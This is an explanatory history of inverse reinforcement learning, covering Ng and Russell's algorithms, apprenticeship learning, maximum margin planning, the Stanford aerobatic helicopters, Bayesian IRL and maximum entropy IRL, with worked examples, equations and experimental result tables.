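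The same sudden change occurs in general. According to Vaidyanath, Ng and Russell observed that the answer is zero above a critical λ and stays well away from zero below it, and they advised choosing a value just below the critical one. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for a value of λ that guarantees an answer of zero, which is 2 in the two-state case. In larger problems, a heavier penalty also tends to set the rewards of more states to zero, leaving nonzero rewards for a few states that matter.

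The program's answer differs from the example's original reward, which was 0 in A and 1 in B. If the designer had known that rewards cannot be negative and had restricted them to between 0 and 1, a variation that Zhu and colleagues allow, the program would have returned the original reward. So part of the answer, including the strength of the preference, comes from the designer's limits rather than from the agent. An agent that barely prefers B and an agent that cares about nothing else produce the same recording, and for both the program reports the largest difference the limits allow.

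### Large state spaces and recorded trajectories

A table with one reward per state is useless for driving, where speeds and positions vary continuously. For such problems, Ng and Russell's next algorithm builds the reward from features, quantities that a designer chooses because they might matter, such as whether the car has collided or is in the right-hand lane:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

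Here φᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in state s, and the algorithm has to find only the weights αᵢ. The value of a policy is also a weighted sum, α₁V₁ + α₂V₂ + …, where Vᵢ is the policy's value if feature i were the whole reward. The optimality condition therefore remains linear in the weights, so a linear program can still find them.

An infinite state space yields infinitely many inequalities, so the algorithm checks only a finite sample of states. It is also possible that no combination of the chosen features makes the demonstrator optimal. The algorithm therefore lets the reward violate some inequalities, but doubles the resulting negative margins before adding them to the sum.

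Both algorithms require the demonstrator's whole policy. The last of the three, which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* presents as the more realistic case, needs only recorded trajectories. It does not need an explicit table of transition probabilities either, but it does need a simulator and some method of finding the best policy for any reward. The Gradient and Vaidyanath describe a loop:

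1. Average the discounted total of each feature over the demonstrator's trajectories, and do the same for a randomly chosen policy by simulating it.
2. Find the weights, each between −1 and 1, that make the demonstrator's value exceed that of the other policy by as much as possible.
3. Find the best policy for the resulting reward, and simulate it to get its feature totals.
4. Add it to the set of rival policies and return to step 2, now comparing the demonstrator with all of them.

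Suppose the two features record whether the agent is in A and whether it is in B. The demonstrator, starting in A, has discounted totals of 1 for A and 9 for B. If the random rival policy is to stay in whichever state it is in, its totals are 10 and 0. The demonstrator's total is 9 lower for A and 9 higher for B, so the weights −1 and 1 separate the two policies best. The best policy for that reward is to switch in A and stay in B. This is the demonstrator's own policy, so another round would add no information. In larger problems, the new policy usually exposes a flaw in the reward. It may score well under the current weights by doing something the demonstrator never does, and the next round then adjusts the weights so that this behavior scores lower. Ng and Russell gave no precise stopping rule, so the loop runs until the user is satisfied with the result.

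### Experiments on small problems

Ng and Russell tested the algorithms on problems for which they already knew the true reward. In the smallest problem, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from the bottom-left square to the top-right, where it receives a reward of 1. It chooses to move north, south, east or west, but 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction. The algorithm received the optimal policy and the transition probabilities and had to recover the reward for each of the 25 squares. IISc shows the results without a penalty and with a penalty of λ = 1.05, and the penalty gave a simpler reward.

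Zhu and colleagues repeated the exercise 25 years later on a 16 × 16 grid with modern software. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (a random reward would score about 0), and the calculation took 1.65 seconds. The best policy under the recovered reward matched the true policy in 94 per cent of states. The constraints guarantee that the demonstrator's policy is optimal under the recovered reward, so the mismatches are presumably ties between equally good actions.

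The mountain car is a standard test problem in which a car has to get from the bottom of a valley to the top of a hill. Its state is a continuous position and velocity, and the true reward is −1 per step until it arrives. Ng and Russell used the feature-based algorithm with 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped features. In a variation, they put the goal at the bottom of the valley, with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere, and used a discount factor of 0.99. The programmer Shaz-5 reimplemented the hilltop version in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, using features of the car's position alone, and obtained a reward with the same structure as the true one.

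The algorithms had a great deal of help in these experiments. In the grid, the algorithm looked for a reward of the right form in each square, and the car's features covered the position that determined its reward. An algorithm could not recover the reward from a feature that has the same value in every state, or from a set of features that omits what the demonstrator cares about. The transition probabilities were also exact. In practice an observer has to estimate them, and small errors can matter when two actions are nearly equally good. Komanduru and Honorio wrote in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that no earlier work had guaranteed that a reward computed from estimated probabilities would make the demonstrator optimal under the true ones. They proved such a guarantee for a modified algorithm, provided that some reward makes the demonstrator's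 action better than every alternative by a clear margin. The data required grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

The strongest assumption was that the demonstrator is optimal. The shuttling agent in the two-state example shows what happens when it isn't. Its choices in A and B contradict each other, so only a constant reward satisfies both. Zhu and colleagues warn that the same can happen with laboratory animals that pursue one subgoal after another, and that the original program is then likely to return zero everywhere. According to Vaidyanath, Ng and Russell's plans for further work included handling noise in the demonstrator's actions and finding rewards that hold only within particular regions when the behaviour as a whole is far from optimal.

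Ng and Russell gave the trajectory-based algorithm the hardest test, a continuous version of the grid. The agent moves about a 1 × 1 square in steps of 0.2, with random noise of up to 0.1 in each coordinate, and receives a reward of 1 in one corner region. Ng and Russell used a 15 × 15 array of bell-shaped features and 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps for each policy, or 150,000 steps per policy, far more data than Rust had. The best policy under the recovered reward differed from the true optimal policy in 3 to 10 per cent of cases, but they found no significant difference in quality when they scored both policies on the true reward. A machine could evidently perform the task as well as the demonstrator without recovering the demonstrator's reward exactly.

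## Performing as well as the demonstrator, 2004 to 2010

In 2004, Ng and his Stanford graduate student Pieter Abbeel built a new method on this observation. Their goal was now a policy that would earn nearly as much of the demonstrator's true reward as the demonstrator does, rather than the reward itself, which the learner never discovers. They called learning a task from an expert in this way apprenticeship learning.

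### Matching feature expectations

Scoring well on an unknown reward sounds impossible, but it becomes possible if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in Ng and Russell's algorithm for large state spaces. Abbeel and Ng assumed that each feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. They gave the name feature expectations to the average discounted feature totals that Ng and Russell's trajectory-based algorithm had already used:

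μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … | π ]

This is a list with one number per feature, and its weighted sum, w · μ(π), is the policy's value. If the learner's list is close to the demonstrator's list, μ_E, their values must be close too:

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector, ‖w‖ is at most 1, and ε is the distance between the two lists. The inequality holds for every permitted w, so the learner does not need to know which one is right. In the two-state example, with one feature for being in A and one for being in B, the demonstrator's feature expectations from A are 1 and 9. A learner with 1.3 and 8.7 is 0.42 away, so it falls short of the demonstrator by at most 0.42 for any permitted w.

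The algorithm that finds such a policy works much like the loop of 2000. In each round it finds the weights that give the demonstrator the largest lead over the policies found so far, solves the forward problem for the resulting reward, and adds the new policy to the collection. Unlike the earlier loop, it has a precise stopping rule, which is to end when no permitted weights give the demonstrator a lead of more than ε over every policy in the collection.

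Abbeel and Ng limited the length of w to 1, which makes finding the weights a quadratic program instead of the linear program of 2000. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, does the same calculation to separate two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* accordingly describes the loop as a contest in which a classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's policy from every policy tried so far, and the policy learner looks for a policy that the classifier will mistake for the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler version, the projection method, which replaces the quadratic program with a short geometric formula.

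When the loop stops, at least one policy in the collection is at most ε worse than the demonstrator under the true weights, but the algorithm does not identify which one. The designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or the learner can mix them by picking one at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. The mixing probabilities bring the average feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's.

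The demonstrator does not have to be optimal. The agent that shuttles between A and B for ever was a problem for the conditions of 2000 because only a constant reward could satisfy them. Starting in A, its feature expectations are about 5.26 for A and 4.74 for B. Suppose the first policy in the collection is to stay in A, which has feature expectations of 10 and 0. The weights that most favour the shuttling agent over this policy reward B and penalise A. The best policy for those weights is to move to B and stay there, which gives 1 and 9. The shuttling agent's feature expectations lie on the line between those of the two policies, so no weights make it better than both, and the algorithm stops. The resulting mixture stays in A for ever with a probability of 47 per cent and otherwise moves to B for good.

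For any reward that depends only on time spent in A and B, this mixture earns as much on average as shuttling, even though the behavior is very different. The features do not count switches, so the algorithm can match them without reproducing the switching. Many policies and mixtures can match the same feature expectations, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later introduced a rule for choosing among them.

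Abbeel and Ng proved that, with k features, the number of rounds is at most of the order of

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) )

They also proved that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ if the demonstrator provides at least

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories. Neither formula contains the number of states, so a huge environment with few features needs no more demonstrations than a small one. The formulas are very cautious, however. With 15 features, 95 per cent confidence and a permitted shortfall of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, the second one asks for about 19,000 trajectories. In a driving experiment with 15 features, Abbeel and Ng used one.

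### Grid worlds and driving styles

Their other experiment used a 128 × 128 grid in which a move went in a random direction 30 per cent of the time. They divided the grid into 64 regions, gave each its own feature, and placed rewards in about a tenth of them. The quadratic-program and projection versions approached the demonstrator's feature expectations at similar speeds, with the projection version slightly faster.

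Abbeel and Ng compared the algorithm with three ways of copying the demonstrator. One repeated the demonstrator's action in any square the demonstrations covered and moved at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region, either its most common action or a random choice with the observed frequencies. The IRL method came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few trajectories, far fewer than the copying methods needed, and the regional rules were too crude ever to come that close. The IRL method needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng specified which regions carried rewards. But it also had the exact transition probabilities, which the copying methods did not use, and none of the three was a strong supervised learner. The result shows that the method needs few demonstrations when the environment is known.

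In the driving simulator, the car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Five features recorded its lateral position, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, which gave 1,200 samples per style at ten samples per second. After 30 rounds, Abbeel and Ng picked a policy by inspection.

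| Style | Time in collision: demonstrator | Time in collision: learner | Weight on collision | Time in right lane: demonstrator | Time in right lane: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 | 59.8% | 60.4% |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 | 47.0% | 57.6% |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 | 70.6% | 74.5% |
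| Off the road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 | 29.1% | 26.7% |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 | 0% | 0% |

The last two drivers collided equally often, but one was aiming at other cars and the other was indifferent to them. The weights on collision reflect this difference, at 0.108 for the first and 0.009 for the second. Abbeel and Ng point out that the theory does not guarantee such sensible weights. The experiment had no true reward on which to score the learned policies, so their evidence of success was that the learner visibly drove in each style and roughly matched the demonstrator's feature totals.

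### Learning costs for a planner

A mixture of policies for one stretch of road is of little use to an outdoor robot that faces a new map and destination every day. Such robots usually have a perception system, which measures things like slope and vegetation, and a planner, which finds the lowest-cost route across a map. Engineers had to turn the measurements into costs by hand, adjusting them until the robot behaved well. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) presented a method that learns this conversion from example routes on several maps. The method produces a single set of weights that gives costs for any new map with the same features.

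Their method requires the demonstrated route to be cheaper than every alternative, by a margin that grows with the difference between the two routes:

w · f(demonstrated route) + L(other route) ≤ w · f(other route) + ζ

Here f adds up each feature along a route, w contains the costs, and L measures how different another route is from the demonstration, for example by counting the map cells on it that the demonstrator did not visit. The slack, ζ, permits violations but penalizes them, so the method tolerates imperfect demonstrations. Setting every cost to zero, the trivial answer that caused problems for the algorithms of 2000, now violates the inequality for every route that differs from the demonstration.

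Suppose a demonstrator follows a road for 12 cells instead of taking a direct route across 8 cells of grass. If a road cell costs 1, a grass cell must cost at least 1.5 for the road to cost no more than the direct route. The margin requires the direct route to cost at least 8 more than the road, one for each grass cell, which raises the minimum to 2.5. On another map, a planner with a grass cost of 2.5 would take a 20-cell road around 10 cells of grass, but would cut across if the road were 30 cells long.

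To find the weights, the algorithm temporarily lowers the costs away from the demonstrated route and runs the planner on each training map. It then raises the cost of features that appear more in the planner's route than in the demonstration, lowers the cost of those that appear less, and repeats. The forward problem still has to be solved in every round, but Ratliff and colleagues could use A*, a fast shortest-path algorithm, on maps too large for a general quadratic-program solver.

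With features from a satellite image, a planner trained on one example route along a road kept to roads in a different part of the image. When the example route went through trees instead, the planner chose routes that stayed hidden among trees. Ratliff and colleagues also tested the method on laser measurements from a helicopter, and compared it with two alternatives. The first was a classifier that copied the demonstrator's next move. It predicted 70 to 85 per cent of moves correctly but produced poor routes. Even at 85 per cent, if the errors were independent, it would get ten moves in a row right only about one time in five. Ratliff and colleagues admit that they had trouble finding good features for the classifier.

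In the other alternative, a trainer labelled areas of the map as having low, medium or high cost after seeing the costs that maximum margin planning had learned. The resulting cost map looked right, but the planner's routes were significantly worse. Even with this help, the trainer could not supply costs that produced good routes, though they could easily have demonstrated one.

Maximum margin planning looks only for costs that make a planner reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, and Ratliff and colleagues did not claim that these costs show what the demonstrator wanted. Abbeel and Ng's method does assume that the behaviour is explained by some reward based on the chosen features. Both methods depend on features chosen by hand. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) reduced this dependence by using simple classifiers to build new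 features during training, and applied the method to outdoor and legged robots.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

Abbeel and Ng's bound keeps the learner's performance close to the demonstrator's, so a learner that matches a bad driver's feature expectations also drives badly. In 2007 Umar Syed and Robert Schapire of Princeton made it possible for the learner to do better than the demonstrator by using something designers often know, whether each feature is good or bad. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* defines the features so that more of each is better, which makes all the weights positive or zero, and requires the weights to add up to 1.

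They treat the problem as a game between the learner, who chooses a policy or a mixture of policies, and an opponent, who chooses the weights that make the learner look worst in comparison with the demonstrator. The learner tries to achieve

v* = max over π of min over w of [ w · μ(π) − w · μ_E ]

The opponent puts all the weight on the feature where the learner compares least favourably with the demonstrator. If the learner collects more of every feature, v* is positive and the learner is better under any permitted reward. v* is never negative, because whatever weights the opponent announces, some policy does at least as well as the demonstrator.

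The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it solves the forward problem, measures the feature expectations of the resulting policy, and shifts weight towards the features on which that policy did poorly. At the end it mixes all the policies in equal proportions. The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for the projection method, so it needs far fewer rounds when there are many features.

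Syed and Schapire tested both methods in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game-theoretic method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
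| Game-theoretic method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game-theoretic method, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method reproduced each driver's faults exactly. The game-theoretic learner had to maintain the fast driver's speed in case only speed mattered, but it halved the collisions. With the bad driver, who drove slowly and tried to hit things, its results were the same as with no demonstrator, so the improvement came entirely from the designer's knowledge that speed is good and crashes are bad. If the designer is unsure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the learner goes back to imitating the demonstrator.

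### What the Stanford helicopters learned

The field's best-known demonstration used real aircraft. Between 2006 and 2010, Abbeel, Ng, Adam Coates and others at Stanford taught radio-controlled helicopters, about 1.4 metres long, to perform aerobatics. A news report, *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008), described them as learning by watching a helicopter flown by a human pilot, though it is less clear what they learned from the pilot.

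Arora and Doshi write that the team used IRL to learn an expert's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to teach a real helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) write in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* that the team tried apprenticeship learning but "eventually gave up and simply recorded reference trajectories from human radio-pilots". The team's own papers contradict parts of both accounts.

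Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, used a reward with 24 features. These were the squares of the helicopter's deviations from a target trajectory, of the accumulated deviations, of the control inputs and of the changes in those inputs. The team recorded a pilot's flight and ran the 2004 algorithm to find weights for the features, but the results were "often unsafe to fly on the helicopter". They therefore chose the weights by hand, comparing each controller with the pilot and adjusting the weights of the features that differed most. They said this followed the philosophy of the IRL algorithm but not its strict formulation.

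For the flips, the team spent about an hour choosing weights that worked in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it did not do when the pilot flew it, so they raised the penalty on changes in the controls. They used the same weights for the rolls. The demonstration guided the reward, but through the engineers' judgement. The paper's conclusion nevertheless credits apprenticeship learning algorithms with determining the reward function, which may be why Arora and Doshi report that IRL learned the reward.

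Trying a bad policy is harmless with a simulated car, but it could crash a helicopter. The 2004 guarantee would not have protected the helicopter, because it applies only to the mixture or to the best policy in the collection. Any single policy may be far from what the demonstrator does, as both policies were in the shuttling example.

Dvijotham and Todorov are also wrong about the 2006 flights, because Abbeel and colleagues specified the target trajectories by hand. Their helicopter flew flips, rolls and two kinds of funnel, a fast sideways circle with the nose or tail pointing at the centre. It completed twelve circuits of the tail-in funnel with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots could keep up that standard for one or two circuits at most. The team later judged the flips and rolls to be only at a novice's level. Repeated attempts at a "tic-toc", in which the helicopter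 swings like an upside-down pendulum, failed because nobody could write down a trajectory that the helicopter was able to fly.

The team solved this problem by learning the trajectory. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, assumed that the pilot had an ideal manoeuvre in mind and that each attempt was a distorted copy of it, with random errors, drift and uneven timing. Their algorithm alternates between aligning the attempts in time and estimating the hidden trajectory that best explains them, given a model of how the helicopter moves. A simple average of the attempts might be physically impossible to fly. The engineers could add advice, for example that a flip should stay in one place. The aligned flights also provided data for a more accurate model of the helicopter at each point in the manoeuvre.

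Coates and colleagues compared this with IRL, which they described as extracting a reward function "rather than a trajectory". The helicopter flew the tic-toc on its first attempt with a learned trajectory and then performed a complete airshow. Its position error in the airshow fell from 3.29 metres to 1.75 metres after the team added data from the helicopter's own flights to the model.

*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) summarised the final procedure. The pilot demonstrated a manoeuvre about ten times, and the team inferred a target trajectory from roughly the best five attempts. They then chose a reward that penalised deviation from that trajectory. A fairly wide range of rewards worked well, probably because the helicopter could almost fly the inferred trajectory, which had often not been true of hand-written ones. There was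 therefore little need for IRL to infer the reward once the target trajectory was good.

| | 2006 flights | 2008 to 2010 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the helicopter | Learned from flight data | Learned, then refined for each manoeuvre |
| Target trajectory | Written by hand | Inferred from several demonstrations |
| Reward | Weights set by hand after IRL gave unsafe ones | Chosen by the team to penalise deviation from the target |
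| Manoeuvres | Flips, rolls and funnels | Also loops, tic-tocs, two airshows and landings without engine power |

The pilot agreed that the later helicopter controllers flew better than he had, which is good evidence for learning from demonstrations. But IRL did not supply the reward for any of these flights, so they provide little evidence for IRL.

Dvijotham and Todorov instead blamed the need to solve the forward problem repeatedly, which they considered unlikely to be feasible for complex physical systems, and proposed a method that avoids it for a special class of problems. The amount of computation is a real difficulty for IRL, but the 2006 paper gives unsafe weights as the reason for abandoning the strict algorithm.

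Learned weights did work on another Stanford robot. Ge's lecture slides, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a four-legged robot whose reward balanced 25 features. The teachers marked the best path for its body across a simple training board and about 20 good footholds. An IRL algorithm turned these labels into weights, which the robot used to plan its way across terrain not used in training.

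## Treating the demonstrator as noisily rational, 2007 to 2018

People who demonstrate a task make mistakes, and the early IRL algorithms had no good way to account for them. Suppose an observer records ten decisions by the agent in the two-state example. Nine take the agent to B or keep it there, and one takes it from B back to A. Because of that one decision, Ng and Russell's optimality condition allows only equal rewards for the two states, as it did for the shuttling agent, even though the other nine suggest that B has the higher reward.

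The methods of 2004 and 2006 handled imperfect demonstrations better, but still had problems, which Brian Ziebart and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Maximum margin planning (2006) tolerates violations of its constraints, but performs poorly when no single reward makes the demonstration both optimal and clearly better than everything else. Abbeel and Ng's method (2004) gives no basis for choosing among the mixtures of policies that match the demonstrator's feature counts.

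The remedy was to give mistakes a probability. Under the Boltzmann model, a demonstrator in state s chooses action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / Σ over b of exp(αQ(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, and α measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system has a particular energy. Researchers later also applied the formula to people's comparisons of two outcomes.

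If B is worth 1 more than A and the discount factor is 0.9, the better action in the two-state example is worth 0.9 more than the worse one in either state. The agent chooses at random when α is 0, picks the better action 71 per cent of the time when α is 1, and picks it 99 per cent of the time when α is 5. For any α above 0, the agent would pick the worse action less often if the difference in value were larger.

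Mistakes now help to estimate the size of a preference. The model best fits an agent that heads for B in nine decisions out of ten when exp(0.9αd) = 9, where d is how much more B is worth than A. With α = 1, this gives d = 2.44. A perfect demonstrator would have revealed only that d is not negative. But α and d appear only as a product, so we cannot tell from the recording whether the agent is careless with a strong preference or careful with a mild one. Researchers usually avoid this problem by treating α as known.

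### A probability for every reward function

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this model to infer a probability distribution over all possible rewards instead of searching for a single one. They gave a small example in which a high reward in any of three states would explain the same policy, and argued that a learner should represent that uncertainty.

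Their method begins with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the observer believes about the reward before seeing any behaviour. Bayes' theorem then combines it with the Boltzmann probabilities of the recorded actions:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The result is called the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir can multiply the probabilities together because they assume the demonstrator follows a fixed policy and is not experimenting.

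Suppose an observer considers three candidate rewards for the two-state agent, with α = 1 and equal prior probabilities: B is worth 1 more than A, the two are equal, or A is worth 1 more than B. After the ten decisions above, their posterior probabilities are 93 per cent, 7 per cent and less than 0.1 per cent. The slip makes the observer less confident that B is worth more, but it doesn't rule out any of the three rewards.

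The designer can also use the prior to encode knowledge about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing, a Laplacian prior (sharply peaked at zero) where most states probably have negligible rewards, and a prior with peaks at both extremes for planning problems with a few valuable goals. They also proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm of 2000 is a special case of their method. When the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, that algorithm finds the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, with its penalty on large rewards acting as the prior.

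Real problems have far too many possible rewards to list, so the algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk among them:

1. Start from a random reward function and find its best policy.
2. Propose a small change to the reward of one state.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal, and if not, repair it with a few steps of policy iteration.
4. Accept or reject the change at random, according to how much more or less probable the new reward is than the old one, and return to step 2.

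After enough steps, the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Step 4 needs only a ratio of two probabilities, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute the constant that makes them all add up to 1. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, under a uniform prior, the walk reaches these proportions quickly if the largest permitted reward is inversely proportional to the number of states. They note that the rewards can be scaled up again afterwards. With α fixed, however, tiny rewards describe a demonstrator who acts almost at random.

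A machine that has to act can plan for the average reward in the posterior. The value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. The best policy for the average reward therefore has the smallest expected loss.

Ramachandran and Amir tested Bayesian IRL on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. One was a reinforcement learner stopped before it had found the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000, and its policies lost less value. The result is more convincing because neither demonstrator followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, but the older algorithm was designed for perfect demonstrators.

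A policy that minimizes expected loss may still not be good enough for a car. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) aim for a policy that is very probably close to optimal, and use the posterior to choose which situation to ask the demonstrator to handle next. An earlier method requests demonstrations where the demonstrator's actions are hardest to predict. If two actions in a state are equally good, it can keep requesting demonstrations there forever, because the choice between them never becomes predictable. Bajgar and colleagues instead choose situations that will reveal whether the learner's own action is wrong. They proved the first guarantee of a very probably near-optimal policy for noisy demonstrators, with α known and a finite number of states, and tested the method on grid worlds.

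### The least committed explanation

Ziebart's team reached a similar formula without starting from a theory of how people make mistakes. They kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the demonstrator's average feature totals. Many distributions over trajectories meet this requirement, so the team chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly. Any other choice would favour some trajectories without support from the data. The physicist Edwin Jaynes had proposed this principle of maximum entropy in 1957.

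Let f(τ) be the list of feature totals along trajectory τ, and f̃ the average of these lists over the demonstrations. For an environment without randomness, the problem is to maximise

−Σ P(τ) log P(τ), subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1

The standard technique, Lagrange multipliers, attaches a weight to each constraint: a list θ for the features and a number κ for the total probability. At the maximum, every trajectory satisfies

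−log P(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + κ = 0

Solving for P(τ) gives

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(θ · f(τ)) over all trajectories

The weights θ began as a mathematical device, but they behave exactly like the weights of a reward function. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

To find θ, the algorithm maximises the probability of the demonstrations. The average log probability is θ · f̃ − log Z, and its gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, is

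f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

The gradient of the log probability is the observed feature totals minus those the model expects. If the drivers use more motorway than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. Maximum margin planning adjusts its weights in much the same way, but it compares the demonstration with one planned route instead of an average over all routes. In an environment without randomness, the log probability has no local maximum below the global one, so repeated small steps lead to the best weights.

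Suppose drivers can take either of two routes to the airport, and take route 1 in 80 per cent of trips. The model requires

exp(r₁) / exp(r₂) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

The reward difference r₁ − r₂ is therefore ln 4, about 1.39. An algorithm that starts with equal rewards predicts that drivers take route 1 on half the trips. They actually take it on 80 per cent, so the algorithm raises route 1's reward until the predicted share is also 80 per cent. If all the drivers had taken route 1, the difference would have grown without limit.

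Describing routes by their features lets the model make predictions about new routes too. If route 1 takes 10 minutes, route 2 takes 14, and time is the only feature, each extra minute lowers a route's reward by 1.39 / 4, or about 0.35. When a third route opens that takes 12 minutes, the model predicts shares of 57 per cent for the 10-minute route, 29 per cent for the new one and 14 per cent for the slowest.

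A road network has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, summing the exponentiated rewards of all the routes onward from each junction. It then works forwards from the start to calculate the expected number of visits to each road under the model. These two passes amount to solving a version of the forward problem, and the algorithm repeats them each time it adjusts the weights.

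The maximum entropy model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, whereas Ramachandran and Amir assigned them to single actions. Suppose a driver can take three equally good routes from A to B, and first chooses between route 3 and a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. Under the action-level model, the two options at the first junction have equal value, so route 3 gets 50 per cent and the others 25 per cent each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. Ziebart's team regarded the action-level result as a flaw, partly because the probabilities change if the same trip runs from B to A. The action-level model can also make the best route less probable than a worse one. The case for the maximum entropy model is less clear when routes 1 and 2 are nearly the same road, because counting them as two full alternatives exaggerates how many drivers will go that way.

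### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart's team built the method to predict drivers' routes. They collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The road network had over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (transitions at intersections). They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on 7,403 trips.

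Each route had 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns and hard right turns. The destination varied from trip to trip, but the weights were the same for all trips and drivers. To save time, the algorithm considered only a limited set of reasonably good routes.

The team gave each model the start and end of a test trip and compared its prediction with the route the driver took.

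| Model | Route distance matched | Trips matched at least 90% | Average log probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-level Boltzmann model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level Boltzmann model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

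Maximum entropy IRL was best on every measure, by statistically significant margins. But most of its gain over the fastest-route model came from learning the drivers' preferences at all, and the action-level model matched only about one percentage point less of the distance. The difference in log probability is more impressive. With natural logarithms, it means the maximum entropy model typically gave the driver's real route nearly three times the probability that the action-level model did.

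Maximum margin planning has no entry in the last column because it produces a route but no probabilities. The team could also use probabilities to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. A taxi heading west is taking a very inefficient route to anywhere in the east, so by Bayes' theorem every eastern destination becomes less likely.

### When the environment is random

A helicopter in wind moves less predictably than a car on a road. For random environments, the 2008 method multiplied the exponentiated reward of each trajectory by the probability of the transitions along it. This approximation assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

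The 2008 approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose a driver can choose between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that yields 3 or −3 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0 on average, so a driver who cares about the average should be indifferent. Under the approximation, the gamble has a weight of ½ exp(3) + ½ exp(−3), about 10, against 1 for the safe action, so the predicted probability of gambling is 91 per cent. The error arises because exponentiating the rewards gives the lucky outcome most of the weight, almost as if the driver could choose it.

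Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by respecting the order of events. A driver cannot know the outcome of a gamble before taking it, so future states must not influence earlier actions. They replaced ordinary entropy with causal entropy, which measures the uncertainty of each action given only the states that the agent has seen so far. Maximising it under the same feature constraints gives a pair of equations, here with a discount factor:

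Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = log Σ over a of exp Q(s, a)

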